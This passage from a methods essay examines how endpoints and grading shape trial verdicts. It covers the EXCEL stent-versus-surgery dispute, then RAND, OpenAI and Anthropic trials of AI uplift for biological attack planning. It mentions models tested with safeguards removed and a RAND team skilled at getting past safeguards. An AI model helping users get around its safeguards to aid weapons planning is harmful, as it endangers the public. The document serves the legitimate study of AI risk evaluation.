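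Taggart had the opposite worry. MDedge's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL* reports his view that a shared threshold puts surgery at a disadvantage. Surgeons handle the heart far more than cardiologists do, so enzymes rise further after surgery even when the patient has had no heart attack in the ordinary sense. Both arguments are plausible, so each definition may produce errors that depend on the trial arm, with one missing events after surgery and the other counting too many.

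Uplift trials can have the same problem. If a laboratory result counts only when the participant has documented each step, people with a chatbot may pass more often simply because their transcripts contain the documentation. Blinding graders to the trial arm would not remove that advantage.

Gregg Stone, one of the trial's lead investigators, has called the definition of a heart attack a "make or break" decision that can determine whether a study is positive or negative.

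### The missing secondary endpoint and the surgeons' withdrawal

The investigators had listed heart attacks under the Universal Definition as a secondary endpoint in the protocol, but did not report them in the three-year or five-year paper. In December 2019 the BBC's Newsnight obtained unpublished trial data. According to the BBC's *Surgeons withdraw support for heart disease advice*, patients with stents had 80% more heart attacks under the Universal Definition than patients who had surgery. The lead researchers called this "fake information". MDedge reports that the BBC also recalculated the composite endpoint with the Universal Definition, and that the result then favoured surgery.

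The European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery (EACTS) and the European Society of Cardiology had jointly written guidelines that recommended either treatment for patients with less severe disease. EACTS withdrew its support for the chapter on left main disease and told its members to disregard it for the time being. Cardiac Interventions Today's *EACTS Withdraws Support of Left Main Chapter of European Guidelines* (2019) quotes its statement that the advice was unsafe if the leaked information proved correct. The European Society of Cardiology stood by the guidelines and pointed out that they rested on more than EXCEL. So did the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, an American body for the specialists who insert stents. It also defended the protocol's approach, on the grounds that it leaves out events too small to have much clinical effect.

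Some of the accusations were wrong. In October 2019, Taggart said the investigators had changed the definition of a heart attack halfway through the trial. The EXCEL leadership replied that the first and last versions of the protocol contain the same definition, and that Taggart had since withdrawn the claim. In his 2020 response, he argued instead that leaving out the promised second definition amounted to a change.

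The leaders' explanation for the omission was also weak. They said that the Universal Definition relies on troponin, another marker of heart damage, which hospitals had measured in only a minority of patients. They added that combining troponin for some patients with CK-MB for others would be unsound because the tests differ in sensitivity. Taggart pointed out that the Universal Definition names CK-MB as the best alternative when troponin is unavailable, and hospitals had measured CK-MB in most patients.

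The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the difference in deaths. The leadership described death from any cause as one of about 35 secondary endpoints, so many that a borderline result in one meant little. If a trial tests 35 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and neither treatment is better on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83%. Taggart answered that death is not interchangeable with the other 34 endpoints. Few readers would treat a difference in deaths as they would a difference in minor bleeding.

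The committee attributed most of the excess deaths to cancer and infection, which the leadership thought stents were unlikely to have caused. Of the 30 additional deaths with stents, 18 were non-cardiovascular, 5 were definitely cardiovascular and 7 were of undetermined cause, according to Cardiac Interventions Today. Taggart considered such classifications unreliable. RECORD's two committees disagreed about the cause of one death in five, which gives his view some support.

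Evidence from other trials has since favoured the leadership on this point. An analysis of EXCEL and three similar trials, with 4,394 patients in all, found no difference in deaths over up to ten years. Medical Dialogues' *EuroPCR 2026* gives the rates as 23.5% with stents and 23.1% with surgery. EXCEL contributed only five years of follow-up, so the analysis can't show what happened to EXCEL's patients after that, but it makes chance a more likely explanation for the excess deaths in EXCEL.

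### What the reanalysis found

Ten months after the BBC's report, the investigators published the comparison they had omitted. In *Implications of Alternative Definitions of Peri-Procedural Myocardial Infarction After Coronary Revascularization*, Gregson, Stone and colleagues (2020) applied both definitions to the patients treated with stents or surgery. They used troponin for the patients who had troponin data, about half, and CK-MB for the rest, the combination that the leadership had called unsound.

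| Definition | Procedural heart attacks, stents | Procedural heart attacks, surgery | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 34 (3.6%) | 56 (6.1%) | −2.4 (−4.4 to −0.5) |
| Universal Definition | 37 (4.0%) | 20 (2.2%) | +1.8 (0.2 to 3.4) |

Both differences are statistically significant, but they are in opposite directions. The risk ratio for stents against surgery is 0.6 under the protocol and 1.8 under the Universal Definition, the same 80% excess that the BBC had reported for heart attacks. Almost all of the reversal comes from the surgery arm, because changing from the protocol definition to the Universal Definition lowered the count there by 36 and raised the count with stents by only 3.

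Those changes were large enough to alter the primary result. Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction* reports that the composite was similar in the two arms under the protocol's definition, at both three and five years, and higher with stents under the Universal Definition. At three years, 137 patients with stents and 135 with surgery had met the primary endpoint. A rough estimate of the reclassified totals adds 3 to the stent count and subtracts 36 from the surgery count, which gives 140 against 99, or 14.8% against 10.3%. The real shift would be smaller, because some of the reclassified patients also had a stroke or died and would still count.

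The result under the Universal Definition also depends on the test. When the investigators used troponin alone, the two arms did not differ significantly. Researchers who choose a well-known definition therefore still have to decide which test to use and what to do when its result is missing.

Gregson and colleagues defended their original definition by arguing that events in a composite should matter to patients, and about equally in both arms. A heart attack under the protocol definition roughly doubled the rate of cardiovascular death over five years (hazard ratio 2.18), with a similar increase after either treatment. Under the Universal Definition, the hazard ratio was 11.94 after surgery and 1.14 after stents. The Universal Definition seemed to identify grave injuries after surgery but mostly harmless ones after stents, so a simple count would treat events of very different severity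 as equal.

This is a good argument for the protocol's definition. It also fits the concern about missing evidence, since doctors may order a tracing or scan after surgery only when a patient is visibly ill. But the figure of 11.94 depends on 20 patients and has an interval from 4.84 to 29.47. The investigators also made the comparison after they knew which definition favoured which treatment. Publishing the other count beside the primary one in 2016, as readers of the protocol had reason to expect, would not have weakened their case, and it would have let guideline writers weigh both.

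### Fixing the rule before the results

EXCEL prespecified its primary definition, which protected the trial from the charge that its investigators had picked the definition after seeing which one favored stents. Prespecification didn't show that the definition was right, because a definition chosen in advance can still be a poor one.

Medical researchers prespecify in stages. They register the trial in a public database, ideally before the first participant enrols, and state the primary outcome and when it will be measured. The protocol describes the whole study. A statistical analysis plan adds details such as the test, the margin, the treatment of missing data and the handling of participants who switch arms, so that a statistician can produce the result without making further choices. EXCEL's protocol described the three-year analysis in detail but, by Taggart's account, left the five-year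 analysis open.

The 2025 versions of the SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists both list four details to specify for each outcome: the variable, its form in the analysis, how it is summarised across participants, and when it is measured. For the museum's clocks from the first section, the variable would be how long a clock runs untouched and how accurate it is at the end. Its form in the analysis would be pass or fail, the summary would be the percentage of passes in each arm, and measurement would start at the end of the week. The phrase "successful repair" would specify none of these details. Under CONSORT, authors should also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not prespecified.

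A change to a trial's plan can be legitimate. EXCEL's investigators planned to randomise 2,600 patients but reduced the number to 1,900 because recruitment was slow. This lowered the trial's power (its chance of detecting that stents were non-inferior if they were) from 90% to 80%. The investigators stated that neither they nor Abbott knew the results when they made the decision. Taggart later asked whether concerns about deaths had played a part, which is hard to settle without a dated record of who had seen which data.

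A sound amendment needs a date, a reason and a decision-maker who has not seen results by arm. The last condition is hard to meet in an open-label uplift trial, because staff who supervise participants can see who has the AI model and who is struggling. If they suggest an easier threshold halfway through, they may be responding to one arm's difficulties without realising it. The laboratory trial of 153 novices also amended its thresholds for success, so the timing of those decisions matters to its result.

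Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the prespecified ones without saying so. Researchers may drop a disappointing primary outcome, promote a secondary one with a better result, or add a new one. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015 against their registrations and protocols. They sent the journals correction letters about discrepancies in 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT checklist but did not reliably enforce it.

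COMPare took a lot of manual work. Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, used GPT-4o to compare the first and last registry entries of 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs. They found that 40.7% of the trials had a meaningful change to their primary outcomes after the trial started. The share was 47.7% for industry-funded trials and 32.9% for the others, and changes became less common over time.

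That 40.7% can't be read as a rate of misconduct, because an open entry in a registry may record the kind of amendment that CONSORT allows, and the researchers did not compare the registrations with published papers. The model was also least accurate on modified outcomes, the type of change it found most often. On 100 records labelled by people, it scored 0.67 out of 1 for detecting modified outcomes, compared with 0.88 for added ones, and modifications appeared in a third of all the trials. Its output is more useful as a list of trials to check than as a judgment on any of them. Uplift studies would be easy to screen this way if researchers registered them consistently.

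EXCEL would probably have passed a check for a switched primary outcome, because its investigators reported the composite they had prespecified. Its failings were an unreported secondary endpoint and an unplanned analysis. A check therefore has to cover every outcome and the tests applied to it, not only the primary endpoint.

### Why trials combine outcomes, and what can go wrong

A composite endpoint allows a trial to be smaller and cheaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 10% to 13%, researchers need about 1,770 patients in each arm, almost twice as many as EXCEL had. If they also count other events, and the rates become 20% and 26%, the proportional increase is the same but they need only about 770 patients per arm. *Mortality after drug-eluting stents vs. coronary artery bypass grafting* notes that every completed trial comparing stents with surgery for left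 main disease has used a composite primary outcome, because of sample size and cost.

The saving depends on the treatment affecting all the events in roughly the same way. *Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* (Montori et al., 2005) proposed checking whether the components matter about equally to patients, whether the more and less important ones occur about equally often, and whether the treatment has a similar effect on each. If not, it advised readers to look at the components separately.

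The components of EXCEL's composite were reasonably similar in frequency, since deaths were nearly as common as heart attacks at three years, though strokes were rarer. They differed widely in importance, because a patient may never notice the enzyme rise that can count as a heart attack. The effects were also inconsistent, with three-year hazard ratios for stents of 1.34 for death, 0.77 for stroke and 0.63 for procedural heart attacks. Only the last was statistically significant on its own, but an average of effects that may run in opposite directions is hard to apply to any patient. The statistician Nick Freemantle called EXCEL a "beautiful textbook example" of a composite going wrong, according to Cardiovascular News' *EACTS speakers question evidence underpinning guidelines for left main revascularisation*.

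A mild and common component can dominate the total. Imagine a drug trial with 1,000 patients in each arm and a composite of death or a hospital visit for chest pain. Thirty patients die in each arm. Among the others, 200 in the control arm and 140 in the drug arm go to hospital with chest pain. The composite is 230 in the control arm and 170 in the drug arm, so the researchers can truthfully announce that the drug reduces "death or hospital visits for chest pain" by 26%, even though it has prevented no deaths.

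Real trials often follow this pattern. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González et al., 2007) reviewed 114 trials and found that treatments tended to have the smallest effects on the most important components. The typical relative reduction was 8% for death and 33% for events of minor importance. Many trials did not report complete results for each component, so readers could not always tell which events accounted for the composite result.

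Most composites also count only a patient's first event. If a patient has a procedural heart attack on the first day and dies in the fourth year, the composite counts the heart attack but not the death. This rule favours the treatment whose serious events happen later. In EXCEL that was stenting, whose excess deaths occurred mostly after the first year.

Which components a composite includes can matter as much as how any one of them is defined. NOBLE, another trial of stents against surgery for left main disease, left out procedural heart attacks and counted repeat procedures to reopen or bypass an artery. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* reports composite event rates of 28% with stents and 19% with surgery, a hazard ratio of 1.58, and stents failed the test of non-inferiority. Deaths did not differ. EXCEL's investigators also calculated a composite that included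 repeat procedures, and the three-year rates were 23.1% with stents and 19.1% with surgery. Stents still met the test of non-inferiority because the margin for that outcome was 8.4 percentage points.

Researchers can reduce these problems by reporting every component beside the total, as *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* recommends. They can also report how many patients had each event at any time, as well as how many had it as their first event. Many uplift trials use all-of composites, which require a participant to complete every task, so the hardest task tends to dominate the result rather than the mildest event.

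### The win ratio

Stuart Pocock, who chaired EXCEL's statistical committee, had proposed an alternative with colleagues in *The win ratio* (2012). Researchers rank the outcomes by importance before the trial. They compare each patient in one arm with each patient in the other, starting with the most important outcome and moving down the list only if the pair is tied. The win ratio is the number of pairs one treatment wins divided by the number the other wins.

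An invented trial has four patients in each arm, all followed for five years, and ranks death above heart attack. In the stent arm, one patient dies in year 2, one dies in year 4 and two have no event. In the surgery arm, one dies in year 3, one survives a heart attack and two have no event. Each cell shows which treatment wins the comparison.

| | Surgery: died in year 3 | Surgery: heart attack | Surgery: no event | Surgery: no event |
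|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stents: died in year 2** | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| **Stents: died in year 4** | Stents | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| **Stents: no event** | Stents | Stents | Tie | Tie |
| **Stents: no event** | Stents | Stents | Tie | Tie |

A composite that counts any event would show events in two of the four patients in each arm, and so no difference. Surgery wins 7 of the 16 pairwise comparisons, stents win 5, and 4 are ties, so the win ratio for surgery is 7/5, or 1.4. The ratio favors surgery because the method ranks a death as worse than a heart attack and an early death as worse than a late one.

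Like the risk ratio, the win ratio can make a small benefit look large when events are rare, because it leaves out tied pairs. If 2 of 100 patients die in one arm and 1 of 100 in the other, and no other events occur, the win ratio is about 2, although about 97% of the pairs are tied. Subtracting losses from wins and dividing by the total number of pairs gives about 1%, which is closer to what a patient would want to know.

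Even when death is ranked first, a lesser outcome can decide most of the result. With EXCEL's five-year death rates of 13.0% and 9.9%, both patients would be alive in about 78% of all pairs (0.87 × 0.901). Each of those pairs would be decided by a stroke or heart attack, or would be tied. Longer follow-up would let deaths decide more of the pairs, so the win ratio can change with the length of a trial even if the treatments work the same way throughout.

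Someone must also decide what counts as a heart attack. Suppose the heart attack in the surgery arm of the invented trial was a rise in CK-MB without supporting evidence, and the researchers use the Universal Definition, which requires such evidence. That patient no longer has an event, and two comparisons that stents had won become ties. Surgery now has 7 wins to 3, so the win ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.3.

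## The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024, in which experts graded written plans

EXCEL's investigators could base their disputed definition on a blood test, but a trial of attack planning produces only text, which someone has to read and grade. RAND and OpenAI each published such a trial in January 2024. RAND's experts scored long plans written by teams, and OpenAI's experts scored short answers written by individuals. Neither organization reported a statistically significant benefit from AI.

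Both results are now out of date, because the models dated from 2023. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list later studies whose findings range from no evidence of uplift to a fourfold gain in accuracy. Anthropic's planning trials of 2025 and 2026 used detailed rubrics to grade plans, and other researchers have moved to computer-based tests and laboratory work. The 2024 trials are still useful because they show how much the verdict on a written plan depends on the grading and the analysis.

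### How RAND's experts scored the plans

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised researchers into three-person teams, called cells, that played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two had the internet and a model (LLM A for one, LLM B for the other), making 12 main cells in total. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan.

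Four experts in biology and four in security then judged how feasible each plan was within their own field. They used a scale from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless), where scores up to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 or more "satisfactory". The main outcome was a viability score, the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan rated 3 on both gets a viability score of 3.0, while a plan rated 5 on one and 1 on the other gets only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. The viability score is therefore a mild form of all-of composite, in which strength in one half of the plan can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

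The experts scored the plans using a Delphi procedure, a structured way of pooling opinions. They first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained why, then the expert who gave the highest did the same, and the others added anything the two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score.

Mouton and colleagues give no statistic for agreement between the experts. They say only that the experts generally agreed on most plans from the start and that discussion changed the scores modestly. But discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, which is more than twice the difference the trial found between its arms. If scores dropped equally in both arms, the comparison between them still holds, much as RECORD's did when a second committee counted more deaths, but the report doesn't break down the drop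 by arm.

Mouton and colleagues also do not say whether the experts knew which cells could use a model. Two of the eight experts worked at RAND and two at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm. Those two organisations supplied all the team members, so some experts could have recognised a colleague's plan. At the meeting, one expert who suspected that a chatbot had written a plan could also have influenced the other seven. Publishing each arm's scores from before the meeting would have let readers check for this.

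### What RAND's null result could rule out

The plans written with a model scored slightly worse on average:

| Average score for the 12 main cells | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B | Both models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

The difference in viability was −0.22 points, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. The biology half of the score went down and the operations half went up, but neither change was significant.

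With only 12 plans, the estimate is very imprecise. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample was large enough to detect a change of roughly one point. But based on the published scores, a true gain of one point would have reached statistical significance only about half the time.

The RAND researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but the comparison between arms can't support that by itself. Their better evidence is that none of the plans reached "satisfactory" and that the chat logs contained nothing of critical value. But the logs also show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, so the trial tested the models with their safeguards on and is weaker evidence of what a user who got past them could have learned.

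A cell's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added three cells to one scenario, all with a model. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 plans, and its success appeared to come mainly from reading the academic literature. Its top rank is uncertain because the cell finished late, so only four experts scored its plan and they never held the meeting. The process lowered the other plans' scores by half a point, and the same reduction would put this plan at about 4.7, below the best of the main cells at 5.11.

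### How OpenAI graded its answers

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of individuals. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. A larger gain among the biologists could therefore come from their version of the model as much as from their expertise.

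Participants answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each question concerned a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn a complete process. Gryphon Scientific wrote a rubric for each question with scales from 1 to 10. Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. Completeness measured whether the answer included the details needed to carry those steps out. The other measures were innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the question.

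With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, which it treated as a marker of concern, although only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, and scores of 9 and 10 were too rare to analyse except for ideation.

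The graders did not see whether an answer came from the AI arm. One outside expert scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores, and an AI model checked them again. OpenAI does not report how closely the graders agreed. The word "confirmed" suggests that the second expert saw the first one's scores. If so, agreement between them would be weak evidence that the scores were reliable, because people find it easier to accept a score than to arrive at it independently. Duke's physicians in RECORD read each file separately for that reason.

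*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends more than either trial reported. It suggests setting a minimum for agreement between graders in advance, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. This statistic measures agreement on scale scores, roughly as kappa does for yes-or-no verdicts. The guidelines also recommend practice sessions before grading starts and checks for graders who become stricter or more lenient over time.

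### Fifty tests or one

OpenAI described its result as "at most a mild uplift" and not conclusive. Whether the result was statistically significant depends on how many hypotheses one thinks the trial tested.

A trial that runs many tests, as EXCEL did with its 35 or so secondary endpoints, will probably find a significant difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and each group. It does not state the total, but five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests and a cut-off of 0.001. No difference met the corrected cut-off. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that alone.

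Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought the real result was in the footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this the core objection to the study. He also thought even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because the trial tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything.

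An invented example shows how the choice changes the verdict. Suppose 25 experts in each arm answer five tasks, and the AI arm averages 0.88 points higher on each. Scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and experts who do well on one task tend to do somewhat better on the others (a correlation of 0.3). The p-values below, like OpenAI's, come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit.

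| What the researchers test | Standard error of the gain | p-value | Cut-off | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, among 50 tests | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.001 | No |
| The average of the five tasks, as the only test | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The same average, as one of four tests | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.0125 | No |

The gain is 0.88 points in every row. Averaging makes it easier to detect because good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out. The separate tests would fail even without a Bonferroni correction, since 0.11 is above 0.05, so much of the failure comes from splitting the data rather than from the correction. The last row is for a researcher interested in both accuracy and completeness, in both experts and students. Those questions are also reasonable, but testing them all reverses the conclusion again.

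Marcus is right that average accuracy was the natural thing to test, and that a non-significant result in a small trial doesn't show that there is no effect. Some readers did conclude that there was none. One forum summary was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, and its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism. But OpenAI mentions no dated plan that named total accuracy as the primary endpoint. Without one, people who call that test "obvious" are judging after seeing which analysis gave a positive result. Completeness, or the number of people who reached a score of 8, would also have been a plausible choice.

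Two of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. One is that more experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it on each of the five tasks. He compared this to five coins all landing heads, a chance of 1 in 32. The comparison requires the tasks to be independent, but the same 50 people did all five, so an AI arm that happened to get slightly better biologists would tend to lead on every task. With the correlation of 0.3 from the example, an AI arm with no real advantage would have the higher average on all five tasks about one time in ten.

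He also pointed out that 4 of 25 experts reached the threshold of 8 on the formulation task with GPT-4, against 1 of 25 without it, a risk ratio of 4. But if five experts were going to reach 8 whatever tools they had, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI arm about 17% of the time. This task was also one of several and was singled out afterwards because the contrast was striking, a practice that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against.

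His remedy of a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test is sound. The guidelines also allow a composite if researchers justify and preregister its weights. The weights matter because an average can hide a very low score at one stage. Someone who scores 9 on four stages and 1 on the fifth averages 7.4, yet the whole attempt would fail at the fifth. RAND's geometric mean of the same scores is 5.8.

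A deeper disagreement is about which error is worse. OpenAI remarked that standard statistics guard mainly against false positives, while a false negative may do far more harm in a test meant to warn of danger. The guidelines are instead stricter about false positives, and set a p-value of 0.005 as the threshold for new claims about AI's effects, which the average in the example would not meet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies altogether and prefers a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. That seems too pessimistic for a trial of 100 people, although it suits a trial of ten. Much of this disagreement would matter less if researchers reported an interval for one prespecified score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, also asks them to state what the experiment did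 and did not have the power to detect.

### When the writing reveals the arm

OpenAI's graders were not told which arm each answer came from, but they may have been able to work it out, because answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to include more relevant detail. Blood tests avoid this problem because a technician who knows that a patient had surgery will still get the same CK-MB reading. A grader has to read the participant's sentences, and a chatbot may have supplied many of them. The guidelines advise removing names and file data, but this leaves the prose unchanged, so graders may still be able to infer the arm from it.

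Even a small bias among graders can distort the measured uplift. Suppose graders add half a point to any answer they believe is AI-assisted, and they guess the arm correctly 80% of the time. In the AI arm, 80% of answers receive the extra half point, which raises the average by 0.4 points. In the control arm, 20% receive it by mistake, which raises the average by 0.1. The model would appear to add 0.3 points even if it had no effect, and that is more than the gain in accuracy among OpenAI's students. If the graders could only guess at random, the bias would raise both arms' averages equally and would not affect the difference between them.

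Style can also raise a score even when graders don't guess which plans had AI help. The guidelines warn that AI may improve scores through superficial fluency or length. OpenAI had the same doubt about its completeness scores, because people who search the web don't always write down every relevant detail they find, while a language model tends to produce long answers. Part of the 0.82-point gain may therefore reflect what the experts wrote down rather than what they learned. Better blinding can't correct this. A rubric that gives points for specific facts helps somewhat, since padding earns no points, but a longer answer still has more chances to include a listed fact.

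One remedy is to rewrite every answer into a standard form before grading, such as a numbered list of steps in plain language with a maximum length. This removes most of the clues, but it takes a lot of work and introduces errors. OpenAI's trial produced about 500 answers, so at 20 minutes each the rewriting would take over 160 hours. The rewriter needs enough biology to preserve the meaning and clearance to handle dangerous material. The rewriter also sees the original style, and may tidy up a muddled answer from the control arm or cut a detail that the completeness score is meant to reward. An AI system could do the work faster, but it might silently correct mistakes. Researchers can check for such changes by having graders score both versions of a random sample of answers.

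Having participants fill in a form themselves would take less work, but the headings would show everyone what a good plan contains. This would help participants without a model most, so the trial could underestimate the uplift.

Researchers can also ask graders to guess the arm of each answer and say how sure they are. If the graders are right about 50 times in 100, the style of the answers probably revealed little about the arm. If they are right 70 times, either the blinding failed or the model improved the answers, since graders may infer the arm from quality. Comparing guesses among answers with the same score helps to separate the two explanations, though RAND's 12 main plans would have been far too few for that. It is best to ask for guesses after all the scores are in, because a grader who expects the question will start looking for signs of a chatbot. Researchers can't use the guesses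 to correct the scores at that point, but they can report how well the blinding held and test whether the result changes when they leave out the answers that graders confidently identified.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) found that experienced researchers regard blinding graders as only a partial remedy, because participants still know whether they have the model.

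## Anthropic's planning trials of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has repeated its trials of written plans as its models have improved, and its published results show how its definition of success changed. In early 2025 its main measure was a points total, as in OpenAI's trial. It then gave more weight to the number of critical failures, which are errors that graders judge to be enough on their own to make a plan fail. By mid-2026 it relied mostly on experts' overall verdicts.

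Until early 2026, Anthropic chose a model's safeguards by assigning it an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, and ASL-4 for models that could substantially help state programmes. The company now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

### A points total for Claude Opus 4

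In the weapons-acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others also had Opus 4 or a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic removed the models' safeguards so that refusals could not hide their capabilities, as may have happened in RAND's trial. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

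Anthropic reported average scores of 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The uplift ratios, which are each model group's score divided by the control group's, were 1.70 and 2.53. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

Opus 4's result was below the lower trigger, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the release of Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as precautionary and provisional. The statistics support that caution. Anthropic reported the control and Opus 4 averages with "± 13%" but did not define that figure. If it is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7, with the 2.8 trigger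 well inside it. If it is the standard error, the interval is wider.

The upper trigger, a fivefold uplift, was impossible to reach in this trial. When the control group scores 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, because nobody can score more than 100%. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative trigger, again without defining it. If it meant a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, that was impossible too. If it meant a score of 80% in the AI group, participants using a strong model could have reached it. Researchers who set a trigger as a ratio need to check it against the score they expect from the control group.

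All the participants made critical failures, including those with Opus 4, so the plans behind the 63% average would not have worked as written. A points total lets strong sections make up for a fatal flaw, so a higher score can show that a model helps people write better plans, but not necessarily that anyone is closer to a working one.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argued that the result still mattered, because participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. It also called written trials imperfect proxies, since they leave out manual skill, access to materials and persistence. Anthropic had run a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures, and found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only internet access, which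 left little room for a model to help.

### Critical failures and a change of threshold

Anthropic used a harder task to look for ASL-4 abilities. Biologists with doctorates wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the rubric, which has 96 points and lists 18 possible critical failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists two results that the company had preregistered as important signals: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The group with Opus 4.5 reached neither, scoring 1.97 times as high as its control group and averaging 5.8 critical failures. Its score fell short by only about one point on the 96-point rubric. The group scored 0.668, and the ratio implies a control score of about 0.34, so it needed more than about 0.68.

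The table lists the averages Anthropic has published for this task. The control scores are calculated from the uplift ratios, and Anthropic's written results do not include the average number of failures for any control group.

| Group | Score (maximum 1) | Implied control score | Critical failures (of 18) | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 9.57 | not stated |
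| With Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 8.36 | 2 |
| With Opus 4.5, as reported in 2025 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 5.8 | 4 |
| With Opus 4.5, as reported in 2026 | 0.61 | not stated | 5.6 | 4 |
| With Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | not stated | 6.6 | 3 |
| With Mythos Preview | chart only | chart only | 4.3 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | chart only | chart only | 4.0 | does not apply |

For the Mythos Preview trial, *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives average scores read from the chart. They range from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for the model working alone.

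The groups had different amounts of time, which makes it hard to compare models, so Anthropic divided each group's score by that of its own control group. But more time also helps people who have only the internet, and a higher control score lowers the ratio. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, while the gap between the AI group's score and its control group's grew by almost half, from about 0.22 to 0.33.

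The score and the number of critical failures can also give different pictures of a model's usefulness. Opus 4.6 scored barely higher than Opus 4, a model two generations older, but people who used Opus 4.6 made almost two fewer critical failures. Between one system card and the next, the score for Opus 4.5 changed from 0.668 to 0.61 and the number of failures from 5.8 to 5.6, with no explanation beside the results. If the control score stayed the same, the change lowers the ratio between the two scores from 1.97, a near miss, to a less worrying 1.8.

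In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, or 10% of the possible total, after further analysis and consultation with experts. It considered the new figure more representative of the difficulties people would have in turning a protocol into laboratory work. The *System Card* omitted the other earlier signal, a score twice the control group's.

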